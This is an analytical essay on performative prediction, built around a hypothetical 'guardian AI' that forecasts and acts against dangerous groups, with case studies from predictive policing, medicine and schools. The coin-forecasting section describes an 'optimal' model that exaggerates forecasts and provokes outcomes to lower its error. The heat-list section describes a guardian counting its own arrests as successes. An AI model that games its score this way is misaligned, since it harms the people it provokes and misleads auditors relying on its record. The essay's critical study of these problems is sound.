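| Chance if left alone | Chance if the guardian acts | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | none |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 and 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
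| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

No correct forecast exists for a dangerous group that the guardian can make safe, which is the case people would build a guardian for. The guardian can issue a correct forecast about a group it should leave alone or one that stays dangerous despite its efforts.

There can be several correct forecasts even without a threshold. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* gives an example in which 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all correct probabilities for the same event. Palacio-Vera describes "trackers", who do whatever they expect others to do, like the depositors in Merton's bank. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, any forecast comes true, so the forecaster needs credibility more than knowledge. His "hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road because they think it will be crowded.

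*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* mentions the precaution of using a forecaster of this kind only where there is a single correct forecast and it is desirable. For a guardian with a sharp threshold, that would rule out the cases in the first two rows of the table, which include most of the decisions that matter.

### Agents that do the opposite

Philosophers have argued about a more extreme version of the problem, called the *paradox of predictability*, which goes back to Michael Scriven's *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*. Anyone could build a lamp with a sensor that reads a prediction and makes the lamp do the opposite, so that it stays off if the prediction is "on" and turns on if the prediction is "off". But if the laws of nature are deterministic, a being that knew those laws and the position of every particle should be able to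 predict everything, including the lamp. Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, asks what would happen if somebody forced such a being to show the lamp its prediction.

A common reply is that the prediction exists but the being cannot disclose it. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) argue that an observer outside the universe could in principle predict all of it, while a predictor inside faces limits because its predictions are themselves physical events with effects. The being can know that the lamp will turn on after it displays "off", but it can't display that knowledge to the lamp.

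Syrakos (2024) argues in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* that the paradox shows only the obvious fact that nobody can predict something while acting to disprove the prediction. Dorst argues in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that the paradox is more serious than philosophers have appreciated and that the existing solutions are inadequate.

Syrakos's description fits the guardian well, whatever the paradox means for determinism. The guardian is a weaker version of the lamp, because its rule makes an attack likely after a low forecast and unlikely after a high one. The group in the running example never hears the forecast, so the contrariness comes from the rule the builders wrote and not from the group.

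Nondisclosure does let the guardian record a correct forecast. It could send 0.6 to the system that orders arrests and write the correct number, 0.1, in a sealed envelope. The envelope must be hidden from that system as well as from the public, because the system would call off the arrests if it read 0.1. The envelope could be useful to an auditor afterwards, but the guardian can't act on the forecast inside it.

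### What sharp thresholds do to the theorem

The 1954 theorem assumes that the predicted quantity is bounded and that the response to the forecast is continuous. Probabilities always lie between 0 and 1, so the first assumption holds for any guardian. A sharp threshold violates the second, and such thresholds are common in administration. Perdomo mentions school counselors who give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed cutoff, and *Introduction to Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, 2024) gives the example of subsidies for people below a certain poverty score. Administrators like cutoffs because they are easy to explain and check. A guardian with the power to arrest people would probably need some for the same reason.

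Suppose that hesitant officials soften the threshold, so that they never approve arrests at a forecast of 0.45, always approve them at 0.55, and become steadily more willing in between. The response is now continuous, so the theorem applies, and for the original group the correct forecast is 0.475. But at that forecast the officials approve arrests only a quarter of the time. The response is also very steep. If the guardian mistakenly announced 0.485, which is only 0.01 too high, the chance of attack would fall by 0.05, to 0.425. The theorem does not establish how precisely the forecaster must know the response, and when the response is steep, the forecaster must know it very precisely.

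Lowering the threshold works better for this group. If the guardian acted on any forecast above 0.05, it could announce 0.1, make the arrests, and be right. But it would then also act against groups with only a 6% chance of attacking. And for the group that arrests would enrage, the only correct forecast left would be 0.7.

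## Performative prediction in machine learning

A guardian would have to make forecasts about thousands of groups, so it would probably use a statistical model, which engineers would refit as new cases came in. If the forecasts affect what the groups do, each version of the model learns from data that the previous version helped to produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write that this idea was missing from the development of machine learning, although engineers often met its effects as "distribution shift", where new data no longer resemble the training data. In 2020 they published a framework for the problem with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic and called it *performative prediction*.

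### A model and the data it brings about

One of the framework's examples is a bank that uses a model to predict which borrowers will default. If the model rates someone as high-risk, the bank charges that person more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. Other customers find out what the bank looks at and change their payment habits. With a different model, the bank would have charged different people more and would now have different data.

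In this framework, θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The *distribution map* D takes θ to D(θ), the distribution of cases that results from deploying the model with those parameters. The response function R gives a very simple distribution map, in which the "model" is a single number *p* and D(*p*) assigns probability R(*p*) to an attack. A distribution map can also describe changes in the cases themselves, such as who applies for a loan and the state of their finances.

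A loss function ℓ(*z*; θ) measures the model's error on a case *z*, for example by the squared difference between forecast and outcome. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over cases *z* drawn from D(θ).

The symbol θ appears twice because the model both makes the forecasts and influences the cases.

A model is *performatively stable* if, on the data its deployment produces, no available model has a lower average loss. Engineers who retrain it on those data get the same model back. For a single yes-or-no event and squared error, this is the condition for a correct forecast, R(*p*) = *p*. A model is *performatively optimal* if no available model has a lower performative risk, where each model's loss is measured on the data that its own deployment would produce.

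Stability is much easier to check than optimality. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, that engineers can confirm stability from one model's data. To confirm optimality, they would need to know how every other model would do on data that mostly do not exist, because nobody has deployed those models.

### What happens when engineers keep retraining

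Suppose a guardian forecasts the number of violent incidents in a province each year, and the province deploys police in proportion to the forecast, so that

incidents = 100 − 0.8 × forecast.

Every January the engineers replace the forecast with the previous year's count. If they start from 0, the next forecasts are 100, 20, 84 and 32.8. The swings get smaller, and the forecast settles near 55.6, where it matches the count, so retraining no longer changes it.

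If the police are more effective, so that the factor is 1.25 instead of 0.8, a stable forecast still exists at about 44.4, but retraining moves the forecasts away from it. Starting from 40, they go to 50, 37.5, 53.1 and 33.6, and the swings grow until the formula gives a negative number of incidents. The real count cannot fall below zero, so the province ends up with useless forecasts that alternate between 100, when there are no incidents, and 0, when there are 100.

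The framework's central theorem gives a condition under which retraining is sure to settle on a single stable model:

ε < γ/β.

- ε is the *sensitivity* of the distribution map. If the parameters change by some amount, the data change by at most ε times that amount. (To measure the change in the data, picture each distribution as a heap of soil and ask how far the average shovelful must travel to turn one heap into the other.)
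- β is the *smoothness* of the loss. It limits how much a change in the data can change the slope of the loss, which is what training follows when it adjusts the parameters.
- γ is the *strong convexity* of the loss, or how sharply it curves upward around its lowest point. In a steep-sided valley, a push of a given size moves the lowest point only a short way.

Together, these mean that changing the deployed model by one unit changes the next model by at most εβ/γ units. If that number is below 1, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most that number. For squared error on a single number, β and γ are equal, so retraining converges if ε is below 1. In the province, ε is 0.8 in one case and 1.25 in the other. Even at 0.8, about a tenth of the initial distance remains after ten rounds, which is slow if each round takes a year.

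More cautious retraining can help. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, describe methods that slow the updates to prevent large jumps between successive models. If the engineers in the province with the factor of 1.25 moved the forecast only halfway toward each year's count, it would go from 0 to 50, 43.75 and 44.5, and soon reach the stable value.

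But caution does not help with a sharp threshold. If a guardian makes arrests when the forecast is above 0.5, even a tiny change in the forecast across that line changes the chance of attack by 0.5. No finite ε therefore exists, and the running example also has no stable forecast to approach. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) call the usual restrictions on how forecasts influence data "patently false in practice", citing, among other examples, doctors who treat every patient above a certain risk. Yet dropping the restrictions would remove the guarantee that retraining converges, since *Performative Prediction* (2020) also shows that retraining can diverge if any one of the framework's three assumptions fails.

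### Why the most accurate model can be miscalibrated

The 2020 paper illustrates the difference between stable and optimal models with biased coins. Take two equally common kinds of coin, one leaning toward heads and the other toward tails. Without any forecast, a heads-leaning coin lands heads with probability 0.5 + μ, where μ is 0.1. The model has one parameter, θ, and announces a 0.5 + θ chance of heads for these coins. The coins, unlike real ones, respond to the announcement, so that the actual chance becomes

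0.5 + μ + εθ, with ε = 0.3.

Everything is reversed for the tails-leaning coins, so it is enough to follow one kind.

A model is stable when the chance of heads it predicts matches the chance that results from its prediction. This requires θ = 0.1 + 0.3θ, which gives θ = 0.1/0.7, or about 0.143. The stable model predicts a 64.3% chance of heads, and the coins land heads 64.3% of the time. Retraining quickly brings θ close to its stable value, from 0 to 0.1, 0.13 and 0.139.

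To find the optimal model, write the expected squared error as the penalty for misstating the chance plus the uncertainty of the outcome, as with the Brier score:

(θ − 0.1 − 0.3θ)² + 0.25 − (0.1 + 0.3θ)².

This simplifies to 0.25 − 0.2θ + 0.4θ², which is lowest at θ = 0.25. The optimal model therefore predicts a 75% chance of heads, and the coins land heads 67.5% of the time. The 7.5-point miss adds about 0.006 to the error. But the exaggerated forecast also pushes the coins further from 50%, which makes them easier to predict and lowers the uncertainty from about 0.230 to 0.219. The total error is 0.225, slightly lower than the stable model's 0.230.

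If these were groups that might attack, the optimal model would have made the dangerous ones more dangerous, and the others safer, to get a slightly better score. For a guardian, the stable model seems clearly better here, because its probabilities match the actual rates of attack and it provokes fewer of the groups most likely to attack. Kehrenberg and colleagues write that whoever deploys a model usually wants the optimal one, which may be true of a company that cares only about its error rate. Whether a forecaster rewarded for accuracy would seek out such gains is a separate question.

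The stable and optimal models are nearly the same when forecasts have little influence. With ε at 0.03 instead of 0.3, the stable parameter would be 0.103 and the optimal one 0.106. The 2020 paper proves more generally that the distance between the two is at most a constant times ε. The choice between them therefore matters most for forecasters with a lot of influence, which a guardian would be designed to have.

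### Looking only where the forecast points

A forecast can also bias the data without affecting the events it predicts. For example, police may record more crime in a predicted hotspot because more officers are there. If engineers train the next model on those records, its forecasts may lead the department to send even more officers to the same place.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) study this with an urn model in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. One officer polices two neighborhoods, A and B. Each morning the officer draws a ball from an urn, puts it back, and goes to A if the ball is red and to B if it is black. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same color goes into the urn. The share of red balls is both the system's estimate of A's share of the crime and the chance that the officer will go to A the next day.

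Even if both neighborhoods have the same crime rate, the urn settles at a random share of red and black balls rather than the correct even split. That share depends on the balls it started with and on luck in the early draws. With one ball of each color at the start, a split near 90 to 10 is as likely in the long run as one near 50 to 50.

If the rates differ even slightly, the result is worse. Suppose a visit to A uncovers a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11%. B then has about 52% of the crime, but the urn will end up sending the officer there practically every day. While visits are evenly split, B gains 11 balls for every 10 that A gains. Visits to B then become a little more common, so B's lead in discovered crime grows larger than its lead in actual crime, and the extra discoveries bring still more visits.

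Crime itself never changes in this model, so a forecast of crime is not performative in the sense used for the guardian, although a forecast of *recorded* crime is. The distribution map covers both because it describes the data that engineers will see.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac had already found such a loop in a simulation of Oakland, California, published as *To Predict and Serve?* (2016). They used an algorithm from PredPol, a program used in Los Angeles and other cities. It assumes that a crime makes more crimes nearby likelier for a while, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. According to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*, they ran it on Oakland's drug crime reports from 2010. They compared the results with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on public health data. The records were lopsided to begin with. Oakland North's *Critics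 say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016) reports 200 times more arrests in West Oakland and near International Boulevard than elsewhere.

The Markup (2021) reports that the algorithm would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighborhoods, and that PredPol answers such criticism by pointing out that it uses no data on race. Excluding race does not solve the problem, because the loop needs only locations. A better objection is that the simulation used no predictions PredPol had made for a police force. It is evidence of what the algorithm does with such records, but not of how officers in Oakland would have behaved.

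The estimate of where drug users lived is also open to dispute, but the loop doesn't depend on it. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where Lum worked, explains that if police find additional crime in the places they target, the algorithm will increasingly favor those places, and data that were representative at the start will become unrepresentative.

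Ensign and colleagues ran their urn model on the Oakland figures. The busiest area had 609 recorded incidents and a randomly chosen area had 7, although estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the busiest area. The model allocated all of the police to the busiest area, whereas an allocation proportional to drug use would have sent 61% of them there.

They propose a simple correction. When the officer discovers a crime, the system draws a second ball and records the crime only if that ball has the other color. If the officer goes to A on 90% of days, the system discards 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. With a 10% chance of discovery in both places, the old rule adds a ball for A on 9% of days and one for B on 1%. The new rule adds a ball for each on 0.9% of days, so the urn can come to reflect the equal rates. To avoid discarding data, the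 system could instead keep every record and give it less weight the more often police visit the area, as survey statisticians do with groups they have oversampled.

The correction also worked fairly well on PredPol's algorithm in a simulation of one year, repeated 300 times. It kept the share of police sent to each area around the right value, though still noisy, whereas the share varied widely from run to run without it.

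Another remedy is to use crimes that residents report, because those reports come in wherever the officer is. Ensign and colleagues emphasize that such reports reduce the bias without removing it, but in their formula the reduction is large. If reported and discovered crimes count equally in the example with rates of 10% and 11%, B gets 53.6% of the visits, where 52.4% would be right. The formula's weak point is its assumption that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate. That assumption would be even weaker for a guardian, because few people would know about a secret laboratory and be able to report it. A guardian would depend mainly on what it discovered for itself, and it would need to keep watching some groups it thought harmless, because reweighting can't recover information about a group it never watches.

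### Valid forecasts under any feedback

Unlike the convergence theorem for retraining, Perdomo's 2025 result on randomized forecasts does not need people to respond smoothly. In its method, the forecaster records its past errors, counting each as the outcome (1 or 0) minus the forecast. For a new case, it considers a candidate number and adds up the past errors, giving more weight to similar cases and to forecasts near the candidate. A positive total means it has been forecasting too low in such cases, and a negative total means too high. It announces the number at which the total is zero, or announces 0 or 1 if there is no such number.

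In the running example, the forecaster would arrive at the familiar mix by itself. Four in five of its forecasts would be at 0.5 or slightly below, and the rest slightly above 0.5, because its errors cancel at that mix.

The method can guarantee more than overall calibration. A guardian that forecasts a 30% chance of attack for every group could be right on average even if half the groups in one region attack and only a tenth of those in another. *Multicalibration* rules this out by requiring the forecasts to match the outcomes within each of many categories chosen beforehand. Perdomo shows that this requirement is equivalent to passing a set of statistical tests. An auditor using those tests could not distinguish the real attacks from simulated ones drawn at random with the forecast probabilities. The auditor might well conclude that the forecaster was very good and had no influence on events.

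Perdomo then asks how good these forecasts are. For yes-or-no outcomes, a forecaster that passes the right tests is also performatively stable, meaning that no rival in a chosen class would have done better on the same data. A stable forecaster can still be much less accurate than possible. The calibrated forecaster in Perdomo's earlier example is stable, yet its error is 0.25 where 0.01 was possible.

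Perdomo suggests that a good forecaster should steer events as well as match them, and that the loss function can include this aim. In the province with the factor of 0.8, a forecast of 55.6 incidents a year comes true. If the guardian forecast 100 every year, it would always be wrong, but the province would have only 20 incidents a year. The forecast of 100 would therefore have a much lower loss if the loss counted incidents instead of errors. But the forecast would then be an instruction to the police, and nobody could use it to find out how many incidents to expect. It would be better to give the police their instructions separately from the forecast.

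Farina and Perdomo have since extended the randomized approach to whole models. In a *stable mixture*, the forecaster picks a model at random from a set for each case, and no single model would have had a lower average loss on the resulting data. A single stable model can be impossible to find, or so hard to compute that an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. But if the loss is convex, a stable mixture can always be found, however people respond.

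The new method needs far fewer deployments than earlier ones. Cutting the remaining error tenfold takes a roughly fixed number of extra deployments per model parameter, whereas earlier methods had to multiply the number of deployments. This suits a social media platform, which might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but replace its model only a few dozen times a year. A guardian, by contrast, could change its model every night but would see few attacks, and in general the number of cases needed still grows as steeply as in Perdomo's 2025 result.

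When forecasts have only a weak and smooth influence, averaging the parameters of the mixture gives a single stable model, so the randomness is unnecessary. Averaging doesn't work with a threshold. If the guardian announces 0.5 four times in five and 0.501 otherwise, the average is 0.5002. But if it always announced 0.5002, arrests would always follow, and the chance of attack would be 0.1.

### What engineers would have to know about the response

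All these results depend in some way on the distribution map, and Fybish and Susnjak say that one of the main challenges in finding an optimal model is that nobody knows the true map. Kehrenberg and colleagues sort methods by how much access to the map they need. At the lowest level, engineers can only deploy a model and wait for data. With a good simulation of how people respond, they can try as many models as they like. Some methods go further and need an explicit mathematical description of the response.

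Kehrenberg and colleagues argue that repeated retraining, which seems to belong at the lowest level because it uses only data, is practical only with a simulation. Their reason is that it can take many rounds and each round needs many cases. A guardian that retrained on real attacks might have to face a large number of them, and the damage they cause, before it found a stable model.

The evidence that these methods work is also rather thin. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded a real distribution map by deploying a range of models and collecting the data that followed each. Most experiments take an ordinary dataset, such as one of loan applicants, and add an invented rule for how people react. These experiments can show that an algorithm works under that rule, but not that terrorists or bank customers follow it.

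The basic framework also has no memory, because D(θ) depends only on the current model. A group that the police raided last year will probably respond differently to this year's forecast than a group they left alone. Some researchers have therefore replaced the distribution map with a *transition map*, in which the next data depend on the current data as well as the model. Slow reactions can make retraining more stable. If only half of the province's incidents adjusted to each new forecast and the rest stayed at last year's level, ordinary retraining would settle at 44.4 even with the factor of 1.25. But a group may become more hostile with each raid, and the engineers would then have to know its history as well as its response to the latest forecast.

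One way to learn the map is to deploy various models, use the results to fit a description of the response, and then choose the model that does best under that description. Some methods also allow for errors in the description by preparing for the worst response reasonably close to it. A guardian that deployed various models would be issuing forecasts, and making or withholding arrests, partly to see what happened.

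Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that when every forecast comes from one fixed model, similar cases always get the same forecast, so the data cannot show what a different forecast would have done. A guardian that forecasts a 0.7 probability of attack for every armed separatist group and arrests the leaders may collect thousands of cases that still don't show how many of the groups would have attacked if it had forecast 0.3 and left them alone.

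## What a good track record shows when forecasts are acted on

Suppose a guardian AI gave each of 1,000 groups a 60% chance of attacking if left alone, and then acted against all of them. If acting cuts the chance of attack to 10%, about 100 groups will attack, and an auditor who compares the forecasts with the outcomes will conclude that the guardian greatly exaggerated the risk. If acting has no effect, about 600 will attack, and the forecasts will look perfectly calibrated. The forecasts also get a better Brier score when acting has no effect (0.24 against 0.34), although about 500 more groups attack.

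The auditor can't fix this by treating poor calibration as a sign of success, because each number of attacks has more than one possible explanation:

| Chance if left alone | Chance after the guardian acts | Attacks | Effect of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 100 | prevents 500 attacks |
| 10% | 10% | 100 | none (the forecasts were false alarms) |
| 60% | 60% | 600 | none |
| 20% | 60% | 600 | causes 400 attacks |

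To tell these cases apart, the auditor would need to know how many groups would have attacked if left alone. Nobody observed that, because the guardian acted every time.

### Harmful models that still rank people well

The auditor could ignore the exact probabilities and check only whether the guardian gives higher ones to the more dangerous groups. Medical researchers often judge models by this ability, which they call *discrimination* and usually measure by the *AUC* (area under the curve). The AUC is the chance that the model gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen patient who had the predicted outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who didn't, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

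Van Amsterdam et al. show that a model can keep a good AUC while its use harms patients. In their hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor grows, and it reserves radiotherapy for the patients likely to live longest, who have slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from patients it could have helped and gives it to patients who gain nothing.

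As a hypothetical example, suppose slow and fast tumors are equally common and that, when everyone got radiotherapy, 70% of patients with slow tumors and 50% of those with fast tumors survived six months. The model's AUC is then 0.60. After the hospital stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast tumors, only 30% of them survive six months. The AUC rises to 0.70, so an auditor would think the model had improved with use.

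Van Amsterdam et al. prove that such cases exist under these conditions:

- The outcome, the treatment and the one patient feature that the model uses are all yes-or-no.
- Before the model arrived, doctors treated either everyone or no one.
- Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold, and this rule separates the two kinds of patient.
- The mix of patients stays the same.

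If no outcome is certain and the treatment never makes the predicted outcome less likely for either kind of patient, the AUC cannot fall, even if the new policy does harm. This holds however accurate the model was on old data. In simulations, the AUC of harmful models rose by more than 0.1 without any extreme treatment effects.

Under these narrow conditions, only one kind of patient gets different care, so a rising AUC means that the gap in outcomes between the two kinds has widened. Either the patients with the better outlook now do even better or the others do even worse, and knowing the old policy is enough to tell which.

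When a guardian starts acting against high-risk groups that nobody acted against before, its AUC should fall if its actions prevent attacks. Suppose half the groups have a 60% chance of attacking if left alone and the other half have a 10% chance. A guardian that can tell them apart has an AUC of 0.77 before anyone acts. If its arrests cut the 60% to 10%, both kinds of group attack equally often and its AUC drops to 0.5, no better than chance. If its arrests instead anger the high-risk groups and raise the 60% to 80%, its AUC rises to 0.85, so officials who chose between two such guardians by AUC would keep the one that provoked attacks.

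### Calibration before and after

Van Amsterdam et al. also consider a model that is calibrated on the old data and whose use leads doctors to treat one kind of patient but not the other. They prove that it stays calibrated afterwards only if, for each kind of patient, either the treatment did not change or the treatment has no effect on the outcome. This is because the model predicts a single survival rate for each kind of patient. If that prediction matches the actual rate both before and after the model is used, the actual rate has not changed.

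"When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies" concludes that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for deciding on treatment. That is slightly too strong. A hospital that stopped giving radiotherapy to patients who gained nothing from it would leave their survival unchanged and spare them the side effects. Similarly, a guardian could do some good by ending pointless surveillance without harming its calibration.

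The result also weakens when a model uses more than one feature. Suppose a guardian forecasts a 60% chance of attack for both separatists and a doomsday cult, and the two groups are equally numerous. If its raids cut the separatists' chance of attack to 30% and raise the cult's to 90%, the forecast is still calibrated on average, even though the raids greatly changed both groups' chances.

Van Amsterdam et al. criticize American and European drug regulators for focusing on predictive performance in their plans for monitoring medical AI. They prefer a trial that gives some randomly chosen caregivers access to the model and compares their patients with those of the other caregivers. Comparing patients before and after deployment is less reliable, because other things may have changed in the meantime.

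### School dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's education department built its Dropout Early Warning System so that schools could help the students it flagged and keep its warnings from coming true. The system, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) dates from 2012 to 2023, estimated each middle school student's chance of finishing high school on time. It labeled about 11% of students high-risk and 6% moderate-risk, and the department advised schools to help the high-risk students first.

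*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that the system ranked students well, with an AUC of 0.80 across about 215,000 students who had received scores in eighth grade. Nearly 97% of the low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of the high-risk students.

The predicted probabilities of graduating were much too low. White students given around a 35% chance, for example, graduated about 80% of the time. Either successful warnings or a bad model would produce this kind of error.

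Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the high-risk label helped by using a *regression discontinuity*, which compares people just on either side of a cutoff. A student got the label if their score plus a margin for error, usually about 0.03, was below 0.785. Students just above and just below that line are nearly alike, except that schools are supposed to help the ones below it first, so any jump in graduation rates at the line is probably an effect of the label.

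The estimated jump was about 5 percentage points, based on 1,888 students close to the line in districts that used the system. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 12 points, so the label may have had no effect. Moving from low to moderate risk had an estimated effect of 2 points, with an interval from −3 to 7. A true effect of 5 points would be valuable, since it is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But it could not explain a forecast that was 45 points too low unless help worked far better for students well below the line, so most of that gap was probably ordinary error.

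The weak result may be due as much to how schools used the forecasts as to the forecasts themselves. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, the department gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what the schools did. Randomized trials of similar systems have not been much more encouraging. Perdomo and colleagues describe a trial in 73 Midwestern schools, about half of which adopted early warnings. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others but no fewer suspensions or low grades.

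Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether the state needed forecasts about individuals. They trained one model on everything known about each student and another only on facts about the school and district. Among the 11% of students each model rated least likely to graduate, 61% of the first model's group graduated, compared with 68% of the second's. The first model was more accurate, but if extra help raises any struggling student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, helping either group produces the same number of extra graduates. The second model would miss some struggling students in good schools, but Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that predictions about whole schools give the state a more actionable way to improve graduation. A guardian's designers could likewise spend years making its forecasts more accurate without improving any decision.

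### Chicago's list of people at risk of gun violence

In March 2013 the Chicago Police Department put 426 people on its Strategic Subjects List, known as the "heat list". The model behind it estimated each person's risk of becoming a homicide victim by counting how often police had arrested them with someone who later became a homicide victim, or with someone who had themselves been arrested with a later victim. District commanders received the names with little guidance on what to do, and most just told officers to contact the people listed.

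The department was unwilling to choose people for the list at random, so Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, compared listed people with unlisted people who had similar links to homicide victims. They started with 17,754 such unlisted people and gave more weight to those who most resembled the listed group in age, arrest record, risk score and other respects. The listed group still had somewhat higher risk scores, so the researchers also adjusted for that difference.

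The list did identify people in danger. Of the 426 people on it, three (0.7%) died by homicide in the following year, a rate more than 200 times that of residents with no criminal record. But those three deaths were a small share of Chicago's 405 homicides that year.

Saunders and colleagues found no significant difference between the listed and comparison groups in the risk of being shot or killed, but the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the list's effect on the odds of being shot runs from a cut of about 60% to a rise of about 75%. Homicides across the city fell by about four a month when the list began, but the decline had evidently started before then, because the researchers found similar falls when they ran the same analysis as if the list had started several months earlier.

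The list's one clear association was with arrests. People on it were 2.88 times as likely as the comparison group to be arrested for a shooting. Saunders and colleagues report that, according to the police, officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. That seems a more likely explanation than police attention driving some listed people to violence. The researchers doubt that this happened, partly because the extra contact with police did not account for the extra arrests, but they could not rule it out. The whole difference is based on nine arrested people in the listed group and five in the comparison group.

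If the police explanation is right, the list may have helped police solve shootings without preventing any. Fortune (2016) reports that Hollywood blamed the implementation more than the idea of predictive policing. The pilot was a weak test of the idea because it involved so little prevention. In more than two-thirds of the 48 presentations the researchers watched at the department's crime meetings, nobody mentioned the list.

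### Robert McDaniel

Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old from the Austin neighborhood, was on the list. According to *Chicago Police Using 'Heat List' to Prevent Violence* (2013), a newspaper report from that August, he had several arrests for minor offenses but only one conviction, for a misdemeanor. A police commander, Barbara West, came to his home and warned him not to commit any more crimes. She knew someone had killed his best friend the year before, and told him he could end up the same way.

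The Verge's *Heat Listed* (2021) describes how a Chicago man's neighbors saw the police come to his door and thought he might be cooperating with them, a dangerous reputation to have. Gunmen later shot him twice. Techdirt's summary of the feature, *How Predictive Policing Got A Chicago Man Shot Twice*, says the predictive policing program itself made him a target.

If that is right, the forecast was self-fulfilling. The police announced that he was in danger of being involved in a shooting, and the way they did so put him in more danger. In a simple audit, the forecast would count as a success for the model.

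One case isn't enough to establish how often this happened. McDaniel had already lost a close friend to violence, and he might have become a victim anyway. The evaluation by Saunders and colleagues is also of little help, because only one of the 22 police districts had a formal program of visits to warn people that they were at risk, and it accounted for fewer than 5% of those listed. Even if the visits were very dangerous, they would barely change the average for the whole list.

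### When the forecaster's own arrests count as successes

By 2016 the Chicago police were citing the list's record as proof that it worked. Monica Davey reported in the *New York Times* that, according to the police, the list included more than 70% of the people shot that year and more than 80% of those arrested for shootings. Of 140 people arrested in a recent raid, 117 were on it. The police superintendent, Eddie Johnson, said, "We are targeting the correct individuals."

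The figure for people shot is more informative, because gunshot victims are counted whether or not the police were watching them. It still doesn't show that the list protected anyone, and it depends on how many names the list contained. RAND's *Pitfalls of Predictive Policing* (2016) puts the number of names at more than 1,000 and adds that having a strong idea of who might be involved in crime is far from being able to prevent it.

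The arrest figures are much weaker evidence, since the police decide whom to arrest. mathbabe's *Chicago's "Heat List" predicts arrests, doesn't protect people or deter crime* (2016) points out that the police arrest people on their list and then use those arrests to demonstrate the list's accuracy. Suppose that 10 people on a list and 10 people in an equally large group off the list each commit a shooting. If detectives start with the list, they might solve eight of the first ten cases and four of the others. People on the list would then seem twice as dangerous, although both groups committed the same number of shootings. Unlike the runaway loops in predictive policing, this error appears in full after one round and doesn't depend on the model learning from the arrests.

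A guardian's track record could be even more circular if its own arrests counted as confirming its forecasts. Suppose the guardian arrests the organizers of all 1,000 flagged groups, and 100 of the groups attack anyway. If a forecast counts as correct only when the group attacks, 10% were correct. If it also counts as correct when the guardian arrests the organizers for planning an attack, 100% were correct, and that would be true even if the guardian had chosen the groups at random.

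But ignoring every foiled plot would be unfair, because each attack that the guardian prevented would then count as a false alarm. A reasonable compromise is to count a plot only if there is evidence for it that is independent of the forecast, such as explosives that the group bought before the guardian began monitoring them. A confession after the arrest would be weaker evidence, and the guardian's own risk score would not count as evidence.

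Courts and prisons have the same difficulty with tools that predict rearrest. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) reports that the best model is right just under 70% of the time over one or two years, which it considers unimpressive given how common rearrest is. If 60% of people were rearrested, always predicting rearrest would be right 60% of the time. Developers often call these tools unbiased because two people with the same age, sex and arrest record get the same score. But if police are quicker to arrest one of them for the same behavior, the scores will reproduce that bias, and so will any test that uses later arrests as the outcome.

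Recent research has not solved this problem. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) examines systems for Baltimore, but a simulation can't measure how real officers and residents respond to a forecast.

Evaluators can do better by using outcomes that the police don't produce. In Chicago, they could use surveys of crime victims and hospital records of gunshot wounds. Similar records would keep a guardian from inflating its successes with its own arrests. Hospitals would count the people hurt in an attack regardless of whom the guardian had flagged, but they couldn't count the people who would have been hurt if the guardian had done nothing.

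## Blowback: when counterterrorism creates new adversaries

Arrests and raids can fail to prevent an attack, and they can also motivate people who previously had no reason to attack. This is usually called *blowback*, a term that began as CIA jargon. In its internal history of the 1953 coup in Iran, which it had helped to organize, the agency warned its officers to keep in mind possible blowback against the United States. The political scientist Chalmers Johnson, a former CIA consultant, popularized the word in his 2000 book *Blowback*, using it for the unintended consequences of policies that the American government had kept secret from its own citizens. Secrecy was important to his argument because people who don't know what their government did abroad will think the retaliation was unprovoked.

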